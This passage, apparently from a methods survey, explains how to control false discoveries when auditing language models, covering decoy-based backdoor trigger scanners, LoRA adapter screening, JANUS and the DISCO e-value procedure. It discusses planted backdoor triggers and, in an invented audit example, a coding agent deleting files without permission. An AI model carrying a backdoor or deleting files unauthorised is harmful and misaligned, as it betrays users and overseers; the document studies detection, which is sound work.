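Some scanners start from a suspected payload and search for a phrase that makes the model produce it. A made-up phrase of the same length and style is a fair decoy only if the scanner did not search for its candidate. Suppose the scanner tries 1,000 phrases on a clean model and keeps the one with the highest score, and that scores differ only by chance. That phrase then beats a single random decoy with probability 1,000/1,001. Decoys would almost never win, and the estimated false-flag share would be close to zero even if every flag were false.

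Real searches can reach very high scores on clean models. In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and planted a backdoor in one of them with the trigger "Tell me seriously." They then searched for three-token phrases (a token is a word or piece of a word) that would make the models label negative reviews "positive." On a scale where 1 means that the model always gives the wanted answer with full confidence, the best phrase scored 0.999 in the backdoored model and 0.9967 in the clean one. The clean model's score was so high because it had learned that words like "captivating" and "loves" belong in positive reviews. In a larger test on film reviews, a scanner that used only this score flagged all ten clean models.

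The same thing happens with payloads that are fixed strings of text. In the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023, the organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a language model, ten for each of 100 payloads, and entrants had to recover the triggers for 80 of the payloads. The winning team found many phrases that worked but that nobody had planted. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the team's phrases produced the payloads almost perfectly, with a score of 0.987 out of 1, but their similarity to the planted triggers was only 0.167. Randomly sampled sentences reach 0.14, according to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026).

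A fair decoy therefore needs its own search. The scanner could choose a decoy payload that nobody planted, similar to the suspected one in length and style, and search for a phrase that forces it, using the same number of steps and the same kind of starting point. The best phrase for the suspected payload competes with the best phrase for the decoy. The null hypothesis is that the model has no planted trigger for the suspected payload, so any phrase that forces it is a by-product of the search. A win for the suspected payload is evidence that someone planted a backdoor with that payload, but not that the winning phrase is the trigger, since the two may look nothing alike.

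Later steps must also treat the decoy and the candidate trigger equally. In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) check each candidate trigger by changing its capitals, inserting special characters or adding a harmless instruction such as "Reply in English", because planted triggers and accidental ones tend to react differently. A scanner that includes such a check must run it on the decoy phrase as well before comparing the scores.

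It is hard to find a second payload that is exactly as easy to force. Li and colleagues come closest in practice. For a model that chooses among at least five answers, they run the same search for every answer and compare the highest result with the others to judge whether it is unusual. On a model that sorts questions into seven topics, the plain search again flagged all ten clean models. The other answers became a usable comparison only after they penalised phrases that push the model in the same direction as ordinary examples of the wanted answer. With this penalty, the more thorough of their two searches flagged one clean model in ten and caught nine or ten of every ten backdoored models.

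This construction suits a list of dangerous payloads drawn up in advance. If the scanner instead picks out a payload because the model produces it unusually readily, the decoy payload must be selected in a similar way, which is hard to do within a single model.

### A clean model as the decoy

Whole models can also compete. A platform that scans a fine-tuned model could train a clean fine-tune of the same base model as a decoy, using data it controls, and run the complete scanner on both. The model with the higher top score wins. The null hypothesis is that the scanned model is also a clean fine-tune and differs from the decoy only by chance. This method works with any scanner, and it accounts for the size of the search because both top scores are taken over the same number of candidates.

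Peculiarities of the base model also affect both targets and decoys. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* scores every token in a model's vocabulary by how much fine-tuning changed the early layers' response to it. In two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base, these raw scores had a correlation of 0.78. Much of a high score therefore comes from the base model rather than a backdoor. The paper corrects for this by comparing each token's score with its scores in a handful of clean fine-tunes. A competition would use the clean models for the same purpose, since a decoy built on the same base would get the same inflated scores.

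The decoy must also resemble the scanned model in how it was trained, and small differences can matter. The paper sets its threshold for flagging a model at the highest score among a few clean fine-tunes. Two other clean models, trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate (the size of the steps in training), scored 5% and 6% above the threshold, so the scanner wrongly flagged two of six clean models. After each model's weight changes were rescaled to a common size, the scanner flagged none of the six and still detected every backdoored model in that test. In a competition, such a difference, if unnoticed, would let clean models beat their decoys too often.

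Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, meet the requirement about as strictly as anyone could. In their scenario, a consumer protection authority orders an image classifier from a company and specifies the data and the training method. The authority then trains its own clean models in the same way, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. These models differ from one another just as an honest company's model would differ from them, so any of them would make a fair decoy. (Berta and colleagues use them to measure distances between models, not for a competition.)

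A platform that hosts strangers' models rarely knows how they were trained, so it might instead make the decoy from the scanned model itself. Li and colleagues fine-tune copies of a suspect model on clean data to choose their scanner's settings, but a copy of a backdoored model may keep the backdoor. Real backdoors would then lose to their decoys about half the time, which would hide many of them and make the estimate of false flags too high. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a more promising starting point, which is to train a public model to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but gets no examples of the hidden behaviour. The paper uses the copy to find prompts on which the two models differ, but it could also serve as a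 decoy. An imperfect copy might score consistently higher or lower than a clean original, and nobody has measured whether it does.

### A claim with its conditions shuffled

Audits often produce claims that a model misbehaves under some condition. In an invented example, an auditor claims that a coding agent deletes files without permission more often when the user sounds hurried. The audit has 200 sessions, half of them with a hurried user. The judge finds unauthorised deletions in 24 of the hurried sessions and 10 of the others, a difference of 14 percentage points. To make the decoy, the auditor shuffles the labels "hurried" and "not hurried" among the 200 sessions and keeps the judge's verdicts fixed. The 34 deletions might now split into 18 and 16, a difference of 2 points, so the real claim wins because its difference is larger.

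The null hypothesis is that deletions are equally common whether or not the user is hurried. If it is true and the sessions are otherwise interchangeable, the real labels are just another random arrangement, so they are as likely as the shuffled ones to give the larger difference. He and colleagues use the same method with patients and healthy people. Of the three constructions, this one has the firmest mathematical basis, and it takes almost no extra compute because the audited model doesn't have to run again. It cannot test a claim without a condition, such as "the agent often deletes files", because there are no labels to shuffle.

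The rule about equal searches applies here too. If the auditor thought of the claim while reading these 200 sessions, it picked a striking difference out of many possible ones, and a shuffled copy of that one claim had no such advantage. The auditor should therefore test the claim on new sessions, or else read the sessions with shuffled labels and propose the best claim it can find there. (Asking a language model to invent false claims is simpler, but such decoys have problems of their own.)

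Shuffling also misses one kind of judge error. Suppose the judge is stricter when the user sounds hurried and counts harmless deletions in those sessions as unauthorised. This bias raises the real claim's score but not the shuffled claim's, because the sessions labelled "hurried" after shuffling are a random mixture. The real claim would then tend to beat its decoy even though it is false. The decoy detects only errors unrelated to the condition, so one still has to check the judge separately for errors that depend on it.

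Finally, the proof assumes independent tests, but claims about the same 200 sessions are not independent. If hurried users also tend to write short messages, a chance excess of deletions in their sessions would support both a claim about hurried users and a claim about short messages.

### A scan of 2,000 models

An invented scan of LoRA adapters, with clean models as decoys, can show how the method would work from start to finish. An adapter is a small file of weight changes that modifies a base model. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, point out that people share adapters through open repositories, and that scanners that must run each adapter are impractical for screening thousands. Adapters also take much less compute to train than whole models, so building a decoy for each is more realistic.

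A platform has 2,000 adapters for one base model. For each of them it trains a clean adapter of the same size, with a training method as close to the uploader's as it can manage. It runs its scanner on all 4,000 and gets a score between 0 and 1 for each. The first few pairs look like this:

| Pair | Uploaded adapter | Decoy adapter | Winner | Winning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.31 | uploaded | 0.97 |
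| 2 | 0.42 | 0.58 | decoy | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.44 | uploaded | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.91 | decoy | 0.91 |

The platform then counts the wins at or above each of several thresholds and computes $(1+D)/T$. The last column shows how many target wins are actually clean adapters, which the platform cannot see. In this example, 40 of the 2,000 uploaded adapters have a backdoor.

| Score threshold | Target wins $T$ | Decoy wins $D$ | Estimate | Clean adapters among the target wins |
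|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 22 | 0 | 4.5% | 1 |
| 0.90 | 30 | 1 | 6.7% | 2 |
| 0.85 | 40 | 3 | 10.0% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 47 | 9 | 21.3% | 11 |
| 0.70 | 71 | 32 | 46.5% | 34 |
| 0 | 1,019 | 981 | 96.4% | 980 |

At a level of 10%, the platform uses a threshold of 0.85 and flags 40 adapters. It estimates that about four of the flags are false, but five are, so the false-flag share is 12.5%. The other 35 flagged adapters are backdoored, out of 40 backdoored adapters in total.

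The decoys are useful even if the platform cannot change its threshold. If it always flags adapters at 0.70, it would have 71 flags after the competition, and its staff could infer from the 32 decoy wins that nearly half of those flags are probably false. Without decoys, they would have a slightly longer list of flags and no estimate of how many were false.

The estimate would be wrong if the clean adapters did not match the uploaded ones well enough. Suppose uploaders train their adapters differently from the platform, and a clean uploaded adapter therefore beats its decoy in two out of three high-scoring pairs. Each decoy win would then represent two false flags. The estimate at 0.85 should then be about 20%, but readers could not detect the error from the table.

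The computation needed for decoys depends mainly on the scanner. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues reduce each adapter to 20 numbers computed from its weights, so scanning 2,000 decoy adapters would take little computation compared with training them. Searching for triggers takes far longer. Li and colleagues report that, on one graphics processor, the faster of their two searches takes 20 minutes for a small model and the more thorough one takes 1,400 minutes. At those rates, scanning 2,000 decoys would take 28 days with the faster search and more than five years with the thorough one.

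The platform couldn't avoid this by using one clean adapter as the decoy for all 2,000 uploads. If that adapter happened to score unusually low, nearly every clean upload would score higher. The platform could instead reduce the compute needed by training perhaps a hundred clean adapters and pooling their scores. The one published model audit that uses decoys pools them, although it studies wrong answers instead of backdoors.

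### JANUS, the closest tested case

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, describe a procedure called JANUS for finding out where a language model's errors concentrate. It starts from a fixed list of yes/no properties of the test questions, such as whether the question is long. For each property, JANUS computes the lift, which is the model's error rate on questions with the property minus its error rate on the rest. With many properties, some lifts will be large by chance. JANUS estimates how many in five steps:

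1. It divides the questions into a discovery set and a holdout set.
2. On the discovery set, it makes $K$ decoys. For each one it picks one of the $L$ properties at random and shuffles that property's yes/no labels among the questions.
3. For a given threshold, it counts the real properties $R$ and the decoys $D$ whose lift is at least that large in either direction.
4. It estimates the share of false findings as

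$$\frac{(L/K)\,D}{\max(R,\,1)}$$

and selects the properties above the lowest threshold at which the estimate is at most 10%.

5. It confirms a selected property if the lift on the holdout set has the same direction and is at least 10 percentage points.

The decoys resemble the shuffled claims described above, but JANUS pools them instead of having them compete in pairs. The factor $L/K$ corrects for the different numbers of properties and decoys. If 3% of the decoys pass, JANUS estimates that 3% of the real properties would pass by chance. The formula has no added 1, and Repantis and colleagues state that the procedure does not guarantee control of the FDR. All the tests use one model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

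The main test was an audit of 160 questions about renewal codes hidden in a set of linked tables. The researchers made some questions harder by requiring three lookups instead of one, from a project to a vendor, then to a subsidiary, then to the code. The model answered 102 questions correctly. With ten properties and 200 decoys, JANUS confirmed six patterns. Five were versions of the same finding, and they matched the difficulty the researchers had built in. The error rate was 65% for long chains of lookups, compared with 7.5% for short ones. In one recorded error, the model gave the vendor's key, as if it had stopped after the first lookup. The sixth pattern was a lower error rate when the needed rows came late in the tables (22.5%, compared with 50%).

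JANUS confirmed no properties on two public benchmarks. The model answered 84 of 150 questions correctly on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and 56 of 115 on a sample of the shorter questions from LongBench v2, which tests understanding of long documents. None of the 7 properties on MuSiQue or the 41 on LongBench v2 passed even the discovery step. In a related test with a different split of the LongBench v2 questions, 20 of 34 properties had a lift of at least 10 points on the discovery set, but only one had a larger lift than 95% of the decoys. Its lift fell from 36 points on the discovery set to 5 on the holdout set.

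JANUS has little power at these sample sizes, so the benchmarks may contain patterns it did not find. Repantis and colleagues simulated data in which one property raised the error rate from 40% to 45%, 50% or 55%. With the LongBench v2 sample size, JANUS confirmed that property in 0.4%, 1.5% and 3.8% of runs. With the sample sizes of the other two audits, it did so in less than 10% of runs even for the largest of these effects. To confirm the property in about 80% of runs, JANUS needed a difference of 36 to 37 percentage points with those two sample sizes and 46 to 47 with the LongBench v2 sample size.

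The researchers also measured how often JANUS finds patterns that do not exist. They shuffled the model's errors among the questions 50,000 times, which destroys any real pattern, and ran JANUS after each shuffle. They compared JANUS with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the standard way to control the FDR with p-values, also at 10%.

| Set-up | Properties | Decoys | JANUS selects something | Benjamini–Hochberg selects something | JANUS confirms something | Benjamini–Hochberg confirms something |
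|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 questions | 10 | 200 | 11.0% | 5.4% | 3.3% | 1.4% |
| MuSiQue | 7 | 100 | 9.9% | 6.6% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 41 | 100 | 23.0% | 4.6% | 8.5% | 1.4% |

Every selection is false in this experiment, so the chance of selecting anything is also the FDR. On the LongBench v2 set-up, the FDR was more than twice the intended 10% at the discovery step. The holdout check reduced it to 8.5%, still six times the figure for Benjamini–Hochberg. On the real data, Benjamini–Hochberg at the 10% level selected the same six patterns as JANUS in the 160-question audit and nothing on either benchmark, so the decoys had no advantage. This is not quite a fair test of decoys, because one can calculate exact p-values for yes/no properties. The case for decoys is strongest where nobody can calculate them, as with trigger searches and language-model judges.

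### What an added 1 would change

The high figure for LongBench v2 comes mostly from having too few decoys. In another series of 50,000 runs, the chance of selecting something fell from 22.6% with 100 decoys to 9.8% with 1,000.

A rough derivation explains why. Without real patterns, the 41 real lifts and the $K$ decoy lifts behave like draws from one pool. With 100 decoys, a single decoy above the threshold adds 0.41 to the numerator, so JANUS can select one property on its own only if no decoy scores as high. The estimate is then zero, however weak the evidence. This happens when the largest of all 141 lifts belongs to a real property, which has a probability of 41/141, or 29%. With 1,000 decoys, each adds only 0.041, and the best property passes if at most two decoys score as high, with a probability of about 11%. The same reasoning for other numbers of decoys gives figures close to those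 that Repantis and colleagues measured:

| Decoys | Derived chance of a false selection | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 50% | 40.4% |
| 100 | 29% | 22.6% |
| 200 | 17% | 14.1% |
| 500 | 15% | 12.5% |
| 1,000 | 11% | 9.8% |

The measured figures are a little lower, probably because many of the 41 properties overlap and so give fewer separate chances of a large lift.

With an added 1, the estimate would be $(L/K)(1+D)/R$. For 41 properties and 100 decoys, with no decoy passing, that is $0.41/R$, which gives 41% for one selected property, 10.25% for four and 8.2% for five. JANUS would therefore need at least five properties with larger lifts than all 100 decoys before it could select any. If the properties were independent, this would happen by chance in about 0.2% of runs. But JANUS could not select a lone real pattern, however strong, with fewer than 410 decoys. Decoys of this kind take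 almost no time to make, so using 1,000 of them with the added 1 would be an easy improvement.

A method that pools its nulls can still guarantee FDR control. In *Discovery-Targeted False Discovery Rate Control*, Gao (2026) compares each test with a pool of $B$ synthetic nulls. Gao counts the synthetic nulls that are at least as extreme as the test, adds one, divides by $B+1$ to get a new p-value, and then applies Benjamini–Hochberg. Gao proves that this controls the FDR if the original p-values are independent and each null test behaves like the synthetic nulls. JANUS's pool does not meet the second condition. Some LongBench v2 properties could apply to as few as 3 of the 55 discovery questions, while others applied to about half. By chance alone, the lift has a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points for a group of 3 and about 13 points for an even split, so the rarest properties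 are the most likely to pass a common threshold by luck.

Pairing each property with its own shuffled copy would solve this problem, because both have the same group size. But the lists are short. With one decoy per property, a level of 10% requires at least ten target wins. The 160-question audit had only ten properties, so its six patterns would not have been enough. With two decoys per property, six target wins and no decoy wins would give an estimate of 1/(2 × 6), or 8.3%.

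## The case for repeated sampling and formal tests

A mass spectrometer breaks up the peptides it measures, so a laboratory has to judge a match from the data it already has. An auditor can sample a language model again, as often as the budget allows, and test a claim on fresh outputs without decoys. Madras and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed this approach furthest in DISCO, a method that proposes claims about a model, tests them and limits the FDR of the final list.

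### Testing one claim

An auditor could test the earlier null hypothesis, that at most 20% of summaries of famous novels exceed 100 words, by collecting 30 new summaries. Suppose 12 of them exceed that length. If the true rate were 20%, the probability of getting 12 or more would be 0.95%, which is the p-value. The binomial formula gives the distribution of scores for a false claim, which the auditor would otherwise have to estimate with decoys. The summaries must be new because the auditor chose the claim to fit the old ones.

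One batch may not settle the matter, and p-values from several batches are awkward to combine. Multiplying them does not work. Ten p-values of 0.5 are no evidence of anything, but their product is 0.001. DISCO therefore converts each p-value into an e-value, a non-negative evidence score whose average is at most 1 when the null is true. Large e-values count against the null. The conversion is

$$E=\kappa\,p^{\kappa-1},$$

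where $\kappa$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the auditor picks in advance. With $\kappa=0.5$ this is $0.5/\sqrt{p}$, so a p-value of 0.25 gives an e-value of 1, and anything above 0.25 gives less than 1. Three invented rounds of the novel test might go like this:

| Round | Long summaries out of 30 | p-value | e-value | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.0095 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.061 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
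| 3 | 11 | 0.026 | 3.1 | 32.4 |

The running product is like the capital of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the null in every round. If the null is true, each bet is fair or worse, so the gambler's average capital never rises above $1. By the optional stopping theorem, this holds even if the gambler uses the results so far to decide whether to continue. The product is therefore also an e-value, and the auditor can stop testing a claim at any point.

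### The eBH rule

An audit tests many claims, so it needs a rule for the whole list. Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, adapted the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for this purpose and called the result e-BH, or eBH. Rank the $K$ claims by e-value, from the largest down. Find the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th e-value satisfies

$$E_{(k)}\ \ge\ \frac{K}{\alpha k},$$

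and report the top $k$ claims. Here $\alpha$ is the chosen FDR level. For ten claims and a level of 10%, the bar is $100/k$:

| Rank $k$ | e-value | Bar | Clears the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 100 | no |
| 2 | 46 | 50 | no |
| 3 | 38 | 33.3 | yes |
| 4 | 32 | 25 | yes |
| 5 | 14 | 20 | no |
| 6 | 3 | 16.7 | no |

The other four e-values are below 2. The rule reports four claims because each has an e-value above 25, the bar for a list of four. These include the top two, even though they fall below the bars at their own ranks.

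The proof that this controls the FDR is short, and *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) gives it in full. Suppose the rule reports $R$ claims. Each false one adds $1/R$ to the false share. The rule reports a claim only if its e-value $E$ is at least $K/(\alpha R)$, so $1/R$ is at most $\alpha E/K$. The false share is therefore at most the sum of $\alpha E/K$ over all false claims, reported or not. Each of their e-values averages at most 1, and there are at most $K$ of them, so the sum averages at most $\alpha$.

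The last step uses only the fact that the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, which holds however the e-values depend on one another. eBH therefore covers overlapping claims, such as the earlier ones about hurried users and short messages, which are common in audits and which the coin-flip argument for decoys does not cover. According to *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (2025), the guarantee of the ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg procedure requires a particular kind of positive dependence. Without it, the false discovery rate can grow by a factor of about $\log K$ for $K$ claims, according to *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* (2025). With 30 claims, a 10% level could become more than 30% in the worst case.

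This robustness reduces power. Wang and Ramdas acknowledge that p-values often detect more when the assumptions behind them hold. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) adds that the FDR of eBH is often far below the level the user set, so the rule leaves out true claims it could have reported.

The decoy rule is a case of eBH. Suppose there are $K$ target-decoy pairs, and each target that wins above the threshold gets a score of $K/(1+D)$, where $D$ is the number of decoy wins above the threshold. Every other target gets zero. The scores of the $V$ false target wins add up to $KV/(1+D)$, and $V/(1+D)$ averages at most 1 by the earlier argument about fair coin flips. Their total therefore averages at most $K$, which is enough for eBH according to *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025), even if some individual scores average more than 1. With $T$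 target wins, eBH reports them all when $T/(1+D)\ge 1/\alpha$, which is equivalent to the decoy rule's condition, $(1+D)/T\le\alpha$. The two camps therefore disagree about whether the evidence should come from decoys or fresh outputs, but not about how to turn it into a list.

### How DISCO searches

The simplest way to use eBH in an audit is to add it at the end. Madras and colleagues did this with several existing search methods. They spent half the query budget on the search and the other half on testing the claims it produced. DISCO instead tests claims while it searches, in repeated rounds:

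1. A language model, the selector, picks a claim already under test or proposes a new one.
2. If the claim is new, an agent fixes the statistical test, the rate under the null and the direction of the effect before it sees any outputs.
3. A separate call to the language model writes a batch of fresh prompts, between 20 and 50 depending on the task, without seeing earlier results.
4. The audited model answers, a judge or a piece of code marks each answer, and the test gives a p-value.
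5. DISCO converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it into the claim's running product.
6. When the query budget runs out, eBH decides which claims to report.

The eBH proof assumes that $K$, the number of claims tested, is fixed in advance, but in an adaptive search that number depends on earlier results. Setting $K$ to the final count is unsafe. If a false claim does well by luck, the selector might spend its remaining queries on that claim and propose nothing new, so $K$ would be small, and the bar low, exactly when a false claim had a large e-value. The safe alternative is to set $K$ to the largest number of claims the budget could allow. A budget of 900 queries in batches of 30 allows at most 30 claims, so $K = 30$. If the search then tests only 12 claims and reports four, each of the four needs an e-value of at least 75, compared with 30 if $K$ were 12.

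DISCO makes the lower bar usable by hiding information from the selector. In the basic version the selector sees only which bin each e-value falls in, such as weak, moderate or strong, and never the audited model's outputs. Within a bin, luck can no longer influence how many claims the search goes on to test. DISCO also freezes a claim, so that it gets no more queries, once its e-value reaches a ceiling or it has had a set number of rounds. (In the experiments with AI models, these limits were 50 and three.) Freezing makes it possible to calculate how false claims behave by simulating them. The resulting bound is

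$$\text{FDR}\ \le\ \alpha E_A+\bar K P_H.$$

$E_A$ is the average e-value of a false claim that has stayed below the ceiling, maximized over the permitted numbers of rounds. $P_H$ is the probability that a false claim reaches the ceiling, and $\bar K$ is the largest possible number of claims. For a level of 5%, up to 30 claims, $\kappa=0.5$, a ceiling of 200 and three rounds, the bound is 5.2%. With more aggressive bets ($\kappa=0.2$) and a ceiling of 50, it rises to 12%, though a tighter calculation gives 6.8%. Lowering $\alpha$ can compensate for this.

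The guarantee requires two further assumptions. First, each output must depend only on its own prompt, which is true of a fixed model without memory but not of a service that changes halfway through the audit. Second, the p-values of false claims must follow a known distribution, which a small randomisation step can ensure for most standard tests. Without the second assumption, the bound rises to $\alpha+\bar K/e_{\max}$, where $e_{\max}$ is the ceiling. With 30 claims, a ceiling of 50 and a level of 10%, the bound is 70%, which is too high to be useful.

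### How many claims held up

Madras and colleagues tested the methods on five tasks. In Word Count, the goal is to find dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. In Hedging, the goal is to find disputed topics on which a model answers without expressing doubt. The goals of the other three are to find when image models draw orange cats, when they draw right-handed people, and which half-finished patterns they can complete symmetrically.

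Nobody has a list of these models' true behaviours, so the researchers measured errors by replication. They gave each reported claim to a fresh verification agent, which was told to try to disprove it and tested it on 100 new queries. They counted a claim as true if its p-value was at most 0.05. To estimate the FDR, they mainly used the Storey estimator. A false claim is equally likely to get a p-value anywhere between 0 and 1, so about half of false claims should have p-values above 0.5, while true ones rarely do. Doubling the number of claims above 0.5 therefore estimates how many are false.

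They compared DISCO with methods that report whatever a language model judges convincing. Self-report consists of asking the audited model about its own behaviour. Adaptive red-teaming uses small batches of difficult prompts, with each batch written in response to the previous answers. The investigator agent does much the same over several rounds but keeps a log of everything it has seen. The table gives averages over the text and image tasks, with eBH and DISCO both set to the 10% level.

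| Method | FDR, text | True claims per run, text | FDR, images | True claims per run, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 93% | 1.0 | 67% | 3.6 |
| Adaptive red-teaming | 45% | 3.1 | 51% | 3.7 |
| Investigator agent | 27% | 4.0 | 53% | 3.5 |
| Self-report with eBH | 1% | 0.5 | 19% | 2.4 |
| Adaptive red-teaming with eBH | 0% | 2.6 | 10% | 2.7 |
| Investigator agent with eBH | 2% | 3.0 | 10% | 2.4 |
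| Search in rounds, $K$ fixed in advance | 1% | 4.4 | 0% | 4.1 |
| DISCO | 0% | 7.1 | 1% | 6.9 |

Adding eBH removed most of the false claims but also an average of 36% of the true ones across the methods. DISCO found over 60% more true claims than a similar search with $K$ fixed in advance. It also found more than the unguarded methods, though these had to stop at a preset number of claims (7.5 per run on the text tasks). DISCO's FDR was so far below 10% that it would have lost few true claims at a stricter level. At 2.5%, it would still have found 6.6 per run on the text tasks.

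The results for DISCO combine two versions, the one with bins and one whose selector sees exact e-values and summaries of the outputs. The version with bins made more true claims per run on the text tasks (8.9, compared with 5.3) and about as many on the image tasks, so hiding the outputs from the selector apparently did no harm.

In the symmetry task, the investigator agent falsely claimed that OpenAI's gpt-image-2 completed half-hidden Chinese characters correctly less than 90% of the time. The model got 95 out of 100 right on fresh images. DISCO and the search with a fixed $K$ both claimed that the model did worse than 90% on columns of stacked symbols, where it got 70 out of 100 right.

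Some lists with eBH exceeded their limit. On the handedness task, the FDR was 29% for self-report with eBH and 21% for adaptive red-teaming with eBH. Madras and colleagues suspect that the prompts for these methods let through claims too vague to test properly. The theorem assumes that the audit's test and the later check are of the same null hypothesis, which a vague claim does not ensure.

A cruder rule reports any claim whose e-value exceeds 10, however many claims the search has tried. It did surprisingly well on the text tasks, finding 7.9 true claims per run with an FDR of 1%. But it limits only the chance that each false claim is reported and doesn't control the proportion of reported claims that are false. In simulations where real behaviours were sparse, its FDR exceeded the chosen level, while DISCO's stayed below it.

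### Auditors from the same family and from others

On Word Count, the researchers audited Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash separately with Gemini 3.5 Flash itself, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each cell gives the FDR, with the number of true claims per run in brackets.

| Method | Gemini auditor | GPT auditor | Claude auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 95% (1.0) | 80% (2.1) | 97% (0.3) |
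| Uniform probing | 68% (1.6) | 56% (1.7) | 57% (1.7) |
| Repeated-sample probing | 82% (1.5) | 20% (4.3) | 52% (1.9) |
| Adaptive red-teaming | 83% (0.9) | 75% (1.6) | 8% (4.9) |
| Investigator agent | 19% (4.3) | 31% (3.2) | 45% (2.4) |
| DISCO | 0% (7.7) | 0% (3.1) | 0% (6.0) |

(Uniform probing spreads its queries evenly over fixed categories of dishes. Repeated-sample probing covers fewer categories but draws several answers to each prompt.)

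The results give mixed evidence on whether an auditor makes more false claims about a model from its own family. The Gemini auditor, which shares a family with the audited model, had the highest error rates for three of the five unguarded methods but the lowest for the investigator agent. It also found the most true claims with DISCO. Three auditors are too few to separate the effect of family from differences in ability, and GPT-4o is a much older model than the other two. Changing the auditor took the FDR of adaptive red-teaming from 83% to 8%, so an error rate measured with one auditor may be a poor guide to the rate with another. DISCO kept its FDR near zero with all three, and the choice of auditor affected only how much it found.

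### Finding the side effects of a change

A second system, described by Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, tests claims about how a model differs before and after it is modified. The system sorts prompts into groups by topic and collects answers from both versions. For each group, a language model reads 20 answers from each version and writes a claim about the difference. Another model, the discriminator, gets the claim and one answer to a held-out prompt, with no label showing which version wrote it. It rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits each side of the claimed difference. The claim passes if the ratings separate the versions well enough. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the FDR to 5%.

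In a test with a known answer, the researchers instructed one of two identical models to adopt a persona, such as a believer in Taoism. They tried 36 personas four times each. In every run, at least one validated claim described the right persona, even though prompts about the persona itself did not count.

They then applied the system to three real modifications: training a model on a stronger model's reasoning, changing ten facts in a model's weights, and making a model forget Harry Potter. The table shows the average number of claims that passed over three runs, with the number tested in the column heading.

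| Modification | Personality statements (135) | Unfinished Wikipedia sentences (50) | Questions about misconceptions (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Ten changed facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

One of the ten edits set a man's last place of residence to Tirana, the capital of Albania. The edited model mentioned Albania and the USSR in unrelated answers and described entertainers as political figures. Its answers to standard yes/no questions about its personality had barely changed.

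Pope and colleagues take the zero in the last row as a sign that their system does not invent differences. This result is encouraging, but a test with little power would also give zero. Comparing two copies of the same model would be a more direct check, since every claim that passed would be false.

A claim passes when the test rejects the null hypothesis that the discriminator cannot use the claim to tell the versions apart. Claims often combine several differences in tone, content and opinion, and one accurate part may be enough for the whole claim to pass. Pope and colleagues say that a validated claim need not be right in every clause.

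### A biased judge

Fresh samples average out random errors but not systematic ones. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 30% of harmless conversations as deceptive, and the null is that the audited model deceives in at most 10% of conversations. An honest model would then typically get 9 marks out of 30, with a p-value of 0.002 and an e-value of about 11. After two such rounds, the product of the e-values is 124, past DISCO's ceiling of 50. Replicating the test on 100 conversations would not help, because the same judge would mark about 30 of them and the claim of deception would look even stronger.

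This problem could affect only some of the experiments. Code counted the words and hedges and compared the two halves of the symmetry images. A model graded the cat and handedness tasks in both the search and the verification, so an error it made in both would not appear in the measured FDR. DISCO's results are therefore more reliable for text than for those two image tasks.

Pope and colleagues compare two models with a blinded judge, which removes some of the bias because a judge that is too strict will be too strict with both models. The choice of judge still affects the counts, as the average number of validated claims about the ten changed facts was 29.3, 14.0 and 16.7 with three different discriminators.

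Auditors can also measure the judge's errors on cases known to be harmless and count only the flags that exceed them. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, take a similar approach to detecting wrong answers. They don't know how their warning scores are distributed on questions that a model answers correctly, so they collect such questions and use them, as Gao uses synthetic nulls, to turn each new score into a p-value. Their method controls the false positive rate rather than the FDR. The p-values are reliable only to the extent that the collected questions resemble the new ones, a condition that decoys must also meet.

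### Patterns that depend on the prompts

Testing a claim about "hurried users" requires actual prompts, and in DISCO a language model writes them. If that model always makes hurried users write in capital letters, the test may confirm an effect of capital letters. The verification agent runs on the same model as the search, so it could well write the prompts the same way. Madras and colleagues mention that a pattern may not hold for prompts generated in other ways, and leave the question to later work.

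The side-effects study shows how much the prompts can matter. The model that had forgotten Harry Potter looked unchanged on 135 groups of personality statements but gave worse answers when completing sentences about people and other subjects. Pope and colleagues also tried each validated claim on prompts from other topics. For training on reasoning, the chance that the discriminator ranked a random pair of answers correctly fell from 74% to 69% on the personality statements. For the ten changed facts, it fell from 63% to 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the differences extended beyond the topic where the system found them, but they were weaker on other topics.

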